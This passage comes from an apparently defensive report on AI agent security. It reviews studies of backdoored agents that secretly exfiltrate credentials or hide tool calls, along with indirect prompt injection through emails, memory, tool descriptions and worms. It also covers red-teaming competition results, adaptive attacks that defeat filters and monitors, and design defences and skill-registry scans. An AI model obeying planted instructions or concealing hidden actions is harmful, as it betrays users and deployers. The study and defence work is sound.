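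For agents, the most direct evidence comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean post-training to turn the models into command-line agents. The backdoor was meant to make the agent respond to a trigger by running a command that fetched a program from the attacker's server and executed it. Some poisoned documents imitated conversations in which an assistant did this. Others stated as fact, in ordinary prose, that the trigger called for the command. The prose documents worked much better, perhaps because post-training teaches a model new ways to respond without correcting what it learned in pretraining.

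One trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user could easily type. With the prose documents, this trigger's final success rate was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Another trigger, a rare string of symbols hidden in material the agent reads, had a success rate of only 10.5% in the largest model. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on ordinary tests (58.5% against 58.3% on average for the largest after pretraining) and almost never produced the command without the trigger.

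These success rates are not comparable with those of most other experiments. Hu and colleagues tried each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. If every prompt had the same chance *p* of success on each try, the rate over 32 tries would be 1 − (1 − p)^32, and 92.7% would correspond to a *p* of only about 8%. If the chance varies between prompts, the average could be higher, but not lower. This method suits an agent that encounters its trigger repeatedly, but it overstates the danger of a single encounter.

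The attack also needed far more than 250 poisoned documents. A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, or about half a million of Hu's documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts over 32 tries, compared with 20% in a comparable run with the full amount. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 Souly and colleagues used to reliably produce gibberish. The figure of 250 should therefore not be applied to agents that take harmful actions after a full course of training.

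It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. The attack's success rose with model size in Hu's experiment, but Graf and colleagues observed the opposite after fine-tuning. They had poisoned models to prefer one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Fine-tuning reduced the shift in preference from 19 percentage points to 2.6 in the largest model (1.3 billion parameters), but only from 18.6 to 7.4 in the smallest (65 million). This poison had no trigger, so ordinary training may have had more chances to correct it, but nobody has directly compared poisons with and without triggers.

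### Recorded sessions and ready-made models

An attacker closer to the vendor needs much less material. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to plant a backdoor, using one test of customer service with tools and another of web browsing. Each backdoor was meant to make the agent send a user's confidential information to an outside server.

| Way in | Success rate in customer service | Success rate in web browsing |
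|---|---|---|
| A supplier provides poisoned sessions | 97.1% with 100 poisoned examples (2.5%) | 99.1% with 454 (1%) |
| The vendor starts from a backdoored model and trains it on clean data | Above 90% | 100% |
| An attacker tampers with tools or websites while the vendor records sessions | 100% with 200 (5%) | 91.7% with 1,242 (2.3%) |

In customer service, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 80 gave a success rate of about 1%, but the rate jumped to 97.1% with 100. The result for the backdoored model is less general than it looks, because a quarter or half of that model's earlier training data was poisoned. A weaker backdoor might not survive as well. Still, the finding fits *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey describing backdoors that remained active after further fine-tuning and carried over to more than ten tasks absent from the poisoned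 data.

Tampering while training sessions are being recorded turns a prompt injection into a lasting fault. A developer has a strong agent, the teacher, use websites and tools, then trains a cheaper model on its sessions. If a page contains hidden instructions and the teacher obeys them, the cheaper model learns to obey them too. To check whether this was just ordinary prompt injection, Boisvert and colleagues gave the cheaper model the same hidden text before training. It obeyed in 17% of customer-service tasks before training and 100% after, and in 41% of browsing tasks before and 91.7% after. The attacker does not need direct access to the training data, but must show the agent the same text again after delivery.

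A vendor would have seen only improvement. In customer service, a 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of tasks before training and 43.8% after training on the tampered sessions. In a separate run, reinforcement learning raised a poisoned model's task success by about 10 percentage points but left the backdoor's success rate at 99.6%, because the reward depended only on finishing the task. Models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were about equally vulnerable. The attack was harder to hide when it interfered with the task. Task success fell to 5% when the trigger sent a browsing agent to the attacker's website.

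In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) acted as a dishonest publisher. They fine-tuned models of 4 and 8 billion parameters to add a second tool call that sent out the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. The models made this call in at least 99.6% of tests with the trigger and at most 0.6% of tests without it, while their accuracy on ordinary requests matched that of a model with clean fine-tuning. The agents never mentioned the extra call in their replies, although the original model, shown the same call, mentioned it over 90% of the time. The training included no reward for silence, only example replies that left the call out.

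Pallakonda and colleagues also trained 161 models with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, however large their share of the data. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor usually also activated without its trigger, which made it easy to find. The threshold is several times the one Boisvert and colleagues found. Pallakonda and colleagues trained a small add-on to the model and used a date as the trigger, whereas Boisvert and colleagues adjusted the whole model, which may explain some of the difference. In both studies, the number of poisoned examples explains success better than their share of the data, but the number needed varies with the attack.

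### Detecting a backdoor

Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoor because testers would have to hit on the trigger by chance. Pallakonda and colleagues found that benchmarks for safety and factual accuracy did not separate poisoned models from clean ones. Screening the training data is also unreliable. Boisvert and colleagues ran four commercial and open safety filters on their poisoned sessions. In the best result, a filter caught 69.3% of the poisoned browsing sessions with no false alarms, but this would still have left more than 370 poisoned examples, enough to install a backdoor. In most other tests, the filters caught fewer than 10%.

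Methods that examine the model or its actions do better.

| Method | Result | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's trigger scanner, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports | Found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors; no false alarms among 13 clean ones | The model itself, to run and inspect |
| Probes that read the model's internal activity, from the same source | Separated imminent misbehaviour from normal operation almost perfectly in controlled tests | Access to that internal activity |
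| Sampling at high randomness, by Pallakonda and colleagues | The harmful call slipped out in 2–4% of untriggered tests; never in the clean model | The model file and a way to recognise the call |
| Comparing the model file with a clean version, also theirs | The poisoned models had changed 1.5 to 2.2 times as much | The original model and the training recipe |
| Checking each tool call before it runs, also theirs | Caught every harmful call; 1.73% false alarms | Only the tool calls |

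Some of these results are narrow. Microsoft's scanner covered models of up to 14 billion parameters, and for the more varied task of writing insecure code, it did not reconstruct a working trigger in all six models. The tool-call monitor was tested on many harmless commands but only one harmful command, repeated in different conversations. A detector can also fail when normal work changes. Boisvert and colleagues tried a monitor that looks for unusual activity inside the model. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless browsing tasks.

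Other methods give an investigator clues about the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of one such method on a reconstructed sleeper agent whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, though none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator would still have to find the exact trigger or decide that the clue was enough to reject the model.

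A benefits agency that buys a finished service can seldom run tests that need the model file. A vendor that builds on another company's model may not be able to run them either. The agency could ask for the results, but the model developer would have to do the testing.

Checking tool calls is more practical, provided the service shows them or the agency can intercept them at its own case system. If the casework agent made 5,000 legitimate calls a day, a false-alarm rate of 1.73% would mean about 87 false alarms a day. The harder problem is detecting a malicious change of address, which looks like any other, whereas sending credentials to an outside server is suspicious in itself. The monitor would have to compare the call with the letter and the case file, as a caseworker would in an approval step.

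### From the laboratory to a real supply chain

A success rate of 97% does not mean that 97% of agents are at risk, because the researchers put the poison in themselves. The probability that an attempted attack causes harm is a product of four factors, each conditional on the ones before it:

P(harm) = P(poison enters training) × P(backdoor survives training) × P(trigger appears) × P(harmful action goes through)

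Most of these experiments test only whether the backdoor survives training. Graf and colleagues estimate the chance that a backdoor gets in, but only for one route and one set of filters. None shows how many attackers are trying or how often commercial developers catch them.

Commercial training also differs from the laboratory experiments. The largest model that Souly and colleagues pretrained had 13 billion parameters, and Hu's largest agent had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect bigger models to be at least as vulnerable, but say they lacked the resources to test this. They add that developers increasingly add a phase of training on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and that nobody knows how this phase affects poisoning.

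An attacker must also know something about the finished agent. Boisvert and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which actions the agent can take, because a call to a nonexistent tool fails. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by using a command that works on many computers, but the casework agent has no command line. Someone who plants web pages years in advance is unlikely to know how its address tool works. A data supplier, a contractor or an employee of the vendor might know, and could corrupt the agent with a few hundred examples. For this agent, the vendor's fine-tuning data and recorded sessions therefore deserve closer questions than the web text used to train the underlying model. The attacker could easily deliver the trigger, because anyone can send the agency a letter.

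The agency can ask where the model and the training data came from, but the answer will not show whether the agent is safe. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) warns that signatures, records of origin and AI bills of materials improve transparency but do not show how a model behaves. In the case Pallakonda and colleagues studied, the publisher was the attacker, so a valid signature would only have confirmed that the backdoored model was the one the publisher meant to release.

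## Experiments that attack agents while they work

Even if an agent's model and software have not been compromised, the agent still reads text written by strangers during operation. To test an agent at this stage, researchers give it an ordinary task, plant hostile text in something it will read, and count how often it does what the attacker wants. In these experiments, the attacker needs only a way to put text in front of the agent, not access to the vendor.

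### From hostile text to a tool call

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe an attack on an email assistant. A user asks the assistant to check for urgent messages. One message looks like marketing but contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attack has five steps:

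1. The model requests the inbox, and the harness runs the email tool with the user's credentials.
2. The harness adds the messages to the prompt, including the hostile one.
3. The model predicts what comes next. If the hostile text resembles a legitimate instruction closely enough, the likeliest continuation is a call that marks the deadline email as read.
4. The harness checks that the tool exists and the call has the right format, then runs it.
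5. The model writes a summary that leaves out the deadline.

At the fourth step, the harness has no record of which passage led to the call, and the email server receives only a normal request from the user's own account. The user gets a tidy summary and misses the deadline. A log of the tool calls would reveal the attack, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that such logs are usually too long and complex for people to check.

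Attackers put most of their effort into the third step. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks they collected into 27 strategies. The most successful was to insert text that looks like the model's own reasoning. Others imitate the markers that separate messages or threaten the model with penalties. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the hostile text presents the attacker's action as a step the agent must take before it can finish the user's task. These strategies fit Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer who is speaking from how a passage sounds.

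### Memory, tool descriptions and other agents

In memory poisoning, the hostile text makes the agent save a note. At the next session, the harness loads the note into the prompt, where it looks like the agent's own record. Deleting the original letter or email does not remove the note. Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in 2024 in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory*, using outside content to plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that sent the user's later conversations to his server. The attacker has to succeed only once, so even a low success rate per attempt can lead to lasting harm.

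Misleading tool descriptions can influence an agent before it calls any tool. The harness gives the model a list of tools, each with a description written by its supplier. A malicious supplier can offer a harmless-looking translation tool and write in its description that the agent must send the tool the full case file before using any other. The agent may obey even if it never needs a translation, because the model reads every description at the start. The descriptions also arrive alongside the vendor's standing instructions, which makes them easier to mistake for legitimate orders. The large tests discussed below put hostile text in tool results, so their success rates do not apply to this attack.

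Hostile instructions can also spread between agents, since one agent's output is often another's input. If an agent follows an instruction to copy the hostile text into everything it writes, the next agent to read that output receives the same instruction. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated such a worm against email assistants in *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024).

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a newer test of whether agents obey messages that appear to come from other agents. OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task with no internet access, only a simulated message board containing planted requests to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke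 this behaviour, so the 52% is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use. A worm would also need agents to pass its instructions on, which this test did not require.

### The hijacking study of January 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an influential early test of these attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* based its tests on AgentDojo, a framework that researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024. AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and a bank. In each test, the agent receives a legitimate task and then encounters data that directs it to a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

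CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting such attacks. AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the workspace tasks and keeping the rest for testing. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

Both figures are for the same model and only the attack changed, although some later accounts describe the 11% as a result for "baseline defenses". The model's success at resisting attacks that were already public gave little indication of how well it would resist new ones. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about a particular workplace.

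CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks separately. They ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to copying a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57%, but some tasks succeeded far more often than others. Downloading and running a malicious program was highly successful and highly damaging. The average is a poor measure of risk because a low success rate for stealing data could matter more than a high one for sending a harmless email.

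### The public competition

A small team can write only so many attacks, so Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, worked with UK AISI and several AI developers to hold a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models, with at least one success against each. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts by 464 participants, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

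The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for programming agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Participants wrote only the hostile passage, such as part of an email or a code comment. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it in its final reply. A program checked the action and a language model judged the reply.

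Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, participants found a successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Across all models, attacks on tool-calling agents worked most often (4.82%), followed by those on computer-operating agents (3.13%) and programming agents (2.51%).

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants could test a text as often as they liked before submitting it for judging, and the organisers counted every test as an attempt. The overall success rate is 3.2% across all attempts but 12.8% across the 67,634 submissions, and neither figure is the chance that a skilled attacker succeeds.

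Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability within a single turn, but an attacker with a stock of proven texts could do better. Participants did have unusual advantages: they could see the conversation leading up to the injection, they knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, and the organisers had asked for the providers' filters to be off. But many participants were inexperienced, and their failed attempts lowered the average. When the researchers later reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model, the success rate rose to 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B, the most vulnerable model, and 2.5% for Opus 4.5.

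In the reruns, the 44 attacks from this set that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, but none of those that had broken Qwen3 worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the model that it was in a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agency uses could therefore develop attacks against a resistant model and expect many to work on weaker ones.

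A more capable model is not necessarily safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between attack success rates and models' scores on a difficult science test (r = −0.31, not statistically significant). The developer and its training methods seemed to matter more. Some caution is reasonable because Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, although participants saw only anonymous model names.

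### Repeated attempts

A success rate of 0.5% sounds small, but an attacker can often try again. The formula for Hu's 32 tries at each prompt also applies here. For *n* independent attempts, each with probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 0.5% and n = 1,000, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99.3%. The attacker needs 139 attempts for a better than even chance. Someone who can email the benefits agency for free could send that many emails in an afternoon.

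The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Real tests rarely meet these conditions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in another Gray Swan benchmark, 4.7% of single attempts against that model succeeded. From that rate, the formula predicts a 38% chance of success within ten attempts and 99% within 100, but the actual figures were 33.6% and 63%.

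The difference probably arises mainly because some attacks or scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose one agent in 20 obeys a hostile text 10% of the time and the other 19 never obey it. The average is again 0.5%, but a thousand attempts on each agent would break only the one in 20. CAISI found a similar pattern when it tried each attack on its five malicious tasks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded.

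An attacker who finds a phrase that partly works can improve it, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. In the competition, successes against several models rose sharply after participants discovered a reusable template. An attacker can also send a text that has already worked to thousands of agents at once, and if those agents use the same model, many may fail together.

The defender can reduce the number of useful attempts. If the benefits agency limits how many letters the agent handles from one sender, and stops the agent when the agency detects an attack, the attacker may never get a thousand tries. This works only if the agency notices failed attacks, which leave no trace in the case records.

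### Results for 2026 models

Newer models resist known attacks much better. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an earlier competition in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The organisers turned the results into a benchmark on which attack success rates were then close to 100%. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Claude models have since done so well on that benchmark that Anthropic no longer reports it.

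Developers now use attacks from Gray Swan's more recent competitions. The table below gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | Attack set | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 attacks, reported by Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Same | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 attacks, reported by OpenAI | Not given in text | 27.0% |
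| GPT-6 Astra | Same | Not given in text | 8.5% |

The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was included in both tests, had 20.0% in one and 27.0% in the other. Astra's reported result also reflects safeguards outside the model, whereas Anthropic tested Opus 5 without them. Both developers used texts that had worked on earlier models, so the results do not show how either model would resist attacks written specifically for it.

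Anthropic also reports tests designed to imitate an attacker who refines the attack. The programming and computer operation tests used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, with 200 attempts per scenario. The web browsing tests used attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts per scenario. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. All results are for models that reason before they answer.

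| Setting | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Operating a computer | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Web browsing | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

For programming, the repeated-attempts formula predicts at least one success in 27 of the 40 scenarios (67%), but only 13 scenarios had one. The few successes were concentrated in certain scenarios, so a buyer whose use resembles one of those would face a risk much higher than 0.56%.

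The safeguards in the browsing test are Anthropic's "auto mode", which inspects tool results before the model acts on them and blocks dangerous-looking tool calls before they run. They also reduced successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, a larger improvement than changing the model brought. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was optimistic about the result of zero successful attacks, though it also cited OpenAI's admission that developers may never fully solve the problem. Anthropic selected the 129 scenarios, so they are not a random sample of real browsing. Even if they were, zero successes would be statistically compatible with attackers succeeding in up to about 2.3% of scenarios.

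The programming test was also less adaptive than it may seem, because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on earlier models before Anthropic used it against Opus 5. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, it was still setting up the programme that would pay outsiders to attack the model directly.

A model that resists attacks well in one setting can do badly in another. In the browsing test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 but 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5, although the two had similar rates in programming (0.45% and 0.31%). VentureBeat reported a similar contrast for the older Claude Opus 4.6. No attack worked in a restricted programming setting, but when the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. The agency would therefore need results from an agent that reads documents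 and calls tools, as the casework agent does.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) noted that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly from a user, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. Claimants' letters reach the casework agent as outside content.

Reasoning before acting does not reliably protect agents from attacks. With Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning lowered the attack success rate from 17.44% to 7.03% in programming but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in browsing. Buyers should therefore ask which settings the vendor used in its tests and whether the product will run with them.

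Not all developers publish comparable figures. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported results for four settings, OpenAI reported one score for known attacks on GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. OpenAI has since added results for repeated attempts.

### Training and filters against adaptive attacks

In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design or adjust the attack. Nasr and colleagues used such attacks on 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaking. In one method, a language model proposes hostile texts, the researchers run them against the defended system, and the texts that come closest to success become the basis for the next round. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

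The table gives the results for defences against prompt injection that they tested in agents.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
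| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model screens text for attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Same | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with only a request to summarise, and flags tool calls that appear both times | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

Known attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A vendor could have honestly quoted these figures for a product that a determined attacker would defeat almost every time.

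Filters fail partly because a hostile instruction can look routine. In one successful attack, the attackers wrote that company policy required staff to delete a tracking file whenever they rescheduled a meeting. A filter strict enough to block this would also block many genuine office messages. Attackers can also use their knowledge of a defence to defeat it. Against MELON, they added a passage telling the agent to ignore the hostile instructions if it was only summarising, so the suspicious call appeared in only one of MELON's two runs.

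These attackers had advantages that an outsider may lack. Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit computing power and, when attacking the filters, gave their search program the filter's confidence score. Someone who writes to the benefits agency would not see that score and might not learn for weeks whether the address has changed. But if the vendor uses a filter that anyone can download or rent, the attacker can practise on a copy first. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of defence, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

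The low rates for 2026 models are consistent with these results. Nasr and colleagues argued that training on a fixed collection of attacks fails against new ones, and that experience with image-recognition models favours generating new attacks during training. OpenAI now trains its models against an automated attacker. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's attacks suggests that the remaining weakness is larger than the internal score implies, though the two tests count attempts differently.

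### Designs that limit what untrusted text can cause

Another defence is to assume that the model will sometimes obey hostile text and to limit what can happen when it does. Dziemian and colleagues recommend this approach because some attacks worked on so many models. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

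The paper describes six designs that follow this rule to different degrees. In the strictest, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results, so hostile text in them cannot steer it. In another, a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Hostile text in a CV could then get that candidate a good rating but could not change other candidates' ratings.

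*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, which allows more complex tasks. One model sees the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a small program that lists the tool calls in order. A second model extracts information from the untrusted text but cannot call tools. Ordinary software then runs the program and tracks where each piece of information came from. Before each tool call, it checks a set of rules, which might forbid sending a file to an address that came from a stranger's email.

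This protection works without recognising an attack, so rewording the hostile text does not help the attacker add a tool call to the program. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated used this kind of design. The guarantee still depends on sound rules and software that enforces them correctly.

In the casework agent, the first model would write the plan from the agency's instructions alone: read the letter, extract any new address, change the address in the relevant case and draft a reply. The hidden paragraph about the former partner could not add a search for another file to the plan. But the software still needs a case number, and if the second model takes it from the letter, the attacker can name the former partner's case and get the same result. The number has to come from a source the sender does not control, such as the staff who register incoming mail.

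Even then, a forged notice of a move would succeed, because the plan is supposed to pass an address from the letter to the address tool. CaMeL could require staff approval for any address that comes from a letter, but the protection would then come from the staff check, not from CaMeL's design. The design also cannot prevent a hostile letter from causing the second model to misstate what the claimant wrote in its summary, and the error could enter the draft reply.

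Agents defended by CaMeL complete fewer tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Some tasks are difficult to plan before reading the data, such as when a user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests.

The performance loss can be much larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since they normally look at the screen before choosing each step. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues addressed this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) by having a model write a plan with alternative branches before it sees any untrusted content. Their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still alter what appears on the screen to push the agent down the wrong branch of a legitimate plan.

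A benefits agency could probably accept these restrictions more easily than a buyer of a general assistant. Its agent repeats a few known procedures, so the designers can write most of the plan in advance. The restrictions would make an agent much less useful to a researcher who wants it to follow leads from one document to the next.

### What the benchmarks leave out

A benchmark tests a model in a particular harness, with particular tools and permissions, so its result can mislead a buyer, as can the model-only documents that Staufer and colleagues warned about. Most of the tests above also leave out the monitoring that might catch a successful attack in a real organisation.

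The simulations may not resemble real work. In the competition, a language model invented some of the tool results, while the programming scenarios, where attacks succeeded less often, used recordings of real sessions. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the recordings may have resembled the models' safety training. If so, tests that are more artificial could overstate the danger. But models may also resist attacks in familiar settings and fail in unusual ones, such as a benefits agency's old case system.

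Participants in the competition also had only a single turn to succeed, so they could not build up an attack over several messages or plant a false note for a later session. An agency that keeps the casework agent's memory for years cannot estimate the risk of such attacks from a single-turn success rate.

Success rates also don't measure how much legitimate work an agent blocks. An agent that refuses to process any letter mentioning a change of address would resist the attack on the former partner, but it would be useless to claimants who have really moved. A buyer's own acceptance test would therefore have to include ordinary letters as well as hostile ones, and a caseworker would have to check the case system to see what happened to both, since the agent's reply may not mention it.

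## Scans of agent components and products on the market

A vendor or integrator may add skills and MCP servers that strangers have published. Researchers estimate how many of these components are dangerous by collecting them from public sites, scanning them automatically, checking some of the results by hand and counting the findings that remain.

### From a public registry to a count

For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) scanned 98,380 skills that they collected in January 2026 from two public registries (websites that list skills for download). They searched each skill's instructions and scripts for 14 warning signs, such as code that gathers passwords, and found 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in an isolated environment containing fake credentials as bait, and 762 did something suspicious, such as sending the fake credentials to an outside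 address. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and agreed that 157 were malicious, or 0.16% of the collection.

Liu, Chen and colleagues treat 157 as a lower bound because each step can miss attacks. They did not re-examine the 94,093 skills that showed no warning signs, and a skill that waited more than 60 seconds before acting would have escaped detection in the test environment. When they reviewed 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% turned out to be attacks that needed several sessions to unfold, and 93.2% contained triggers that had not activated in time.

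### Vulnerable and malicious components

A vulnerable component has a flaw that someone else could exploit, usually because its developer was careless, while a malicious component is designed to do harm. For example, the integrator might give the casework agent a skill that checks postal addresses. A careless author might have the skill download the latest version of outside code each time it runs, so anyone who took over that code could get in through the skill. A malicious author might have it copy every address to a private server.

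Skills and MCP servers both inherit the agent's privileges. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that skills run on the user's machine with the user's full rights. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that a malicious skill can act through any session where the agent is already logged in. For the casework agent, that would include the service account that opens every case file. An MCP server may run on a separate machine, but it still receives whatever the agent sends it and can use any credentials it holds.

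The agency could have a vulnerable component repaired or confined, but it would have to remove a malicious one and replace every key the component could have reached. Even experts disagree about whether a component is vulnerable or malicious. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, rechecked the 157 skills and called a skill malicious only if its author evidently intended to compromise the user. They judged 95 malicious, 34 benign and 28 risky or of uncertain intent. On their count, the malicious share of the January collection falls to about 0.10%. The registries had removed all 157 skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues took this as independent confirmation, but a registry loses little by removing a reported skill.

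### The two ClawHub counts

The best-known scan covers ClawHub, the public skill hub for the open-source agent OpenClaw. In *ClawHavoc* (2026), the security firm Koi reports auditing all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and finding 341 malicious ones. One response to NIST's consultation on agent security gives 824 harmful skills out of about 10,700, although the Koi page it cites has the figure 341 in its title.

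Both numbers come from that page. *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the security firm Antiy, dates Koi's discovery to 1 February 2026, and *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reported the count of 341 on 3 February. On 16 February, Koi updated its page to say that ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills and that its count of malicious skills had reached 824, but it kept the old number in the title.

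The malicious share therefore fell from 11.9% to about 7.7% while the count more than doubled. Koi states that its researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding in the original audit, but it makes no such claim about the 483 additions in its later note. Anyone who quotes the 824 should give its date and treat it as less thoroughly checked.

Koi traced 335 of the first 341 malicious skills to a single campaign. Their descriptions looked professional but told users to first install another program, which stole passwords and other data. Without this campaign, the malicious share would have been 6 in 2,857, or 0.2%, close to the January result. The 11.9% fairly describes what a visitor to ClawHub faced that week, but not the share of skill authors who are dishonest. One attacker also accounted for 54.1% of the malicious skills in the January scan.

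Koi sells protection against such software, so it has a commercial interest in reporting the threat. However, Unit 42 notes that Trend Micro separately confirmed ClawHub skills that spread the same password-stealing program. Unit 42 also cites Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills Bitdefender analysed in the first weeks carried malicious code.

### Why the rates differ so much

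Three other large scans show how much results depend on what researchers count. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) looked for vulnerabilities of any kind in skills collected in December 2025. *MalSkills* (2026) looked for malicious skills in seven registries. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) collected 238,180 skills and compared the verdicts of several scanners.

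| Scan | Skills scanned | What it counted | Rate | Check by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% | 200 skills, to measure the scanner's accuracy |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Confirmed malicious | 0.16% | All 762 skills that behaved suspiciously |
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 | Malicious | 11.9% | Every finding, according to Koi |
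| Koi, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | Malicious | About 7.7% | Not stated |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | Confirmed malicious | 0.27% | All 620 flagged skills, of which 400 were malicious |
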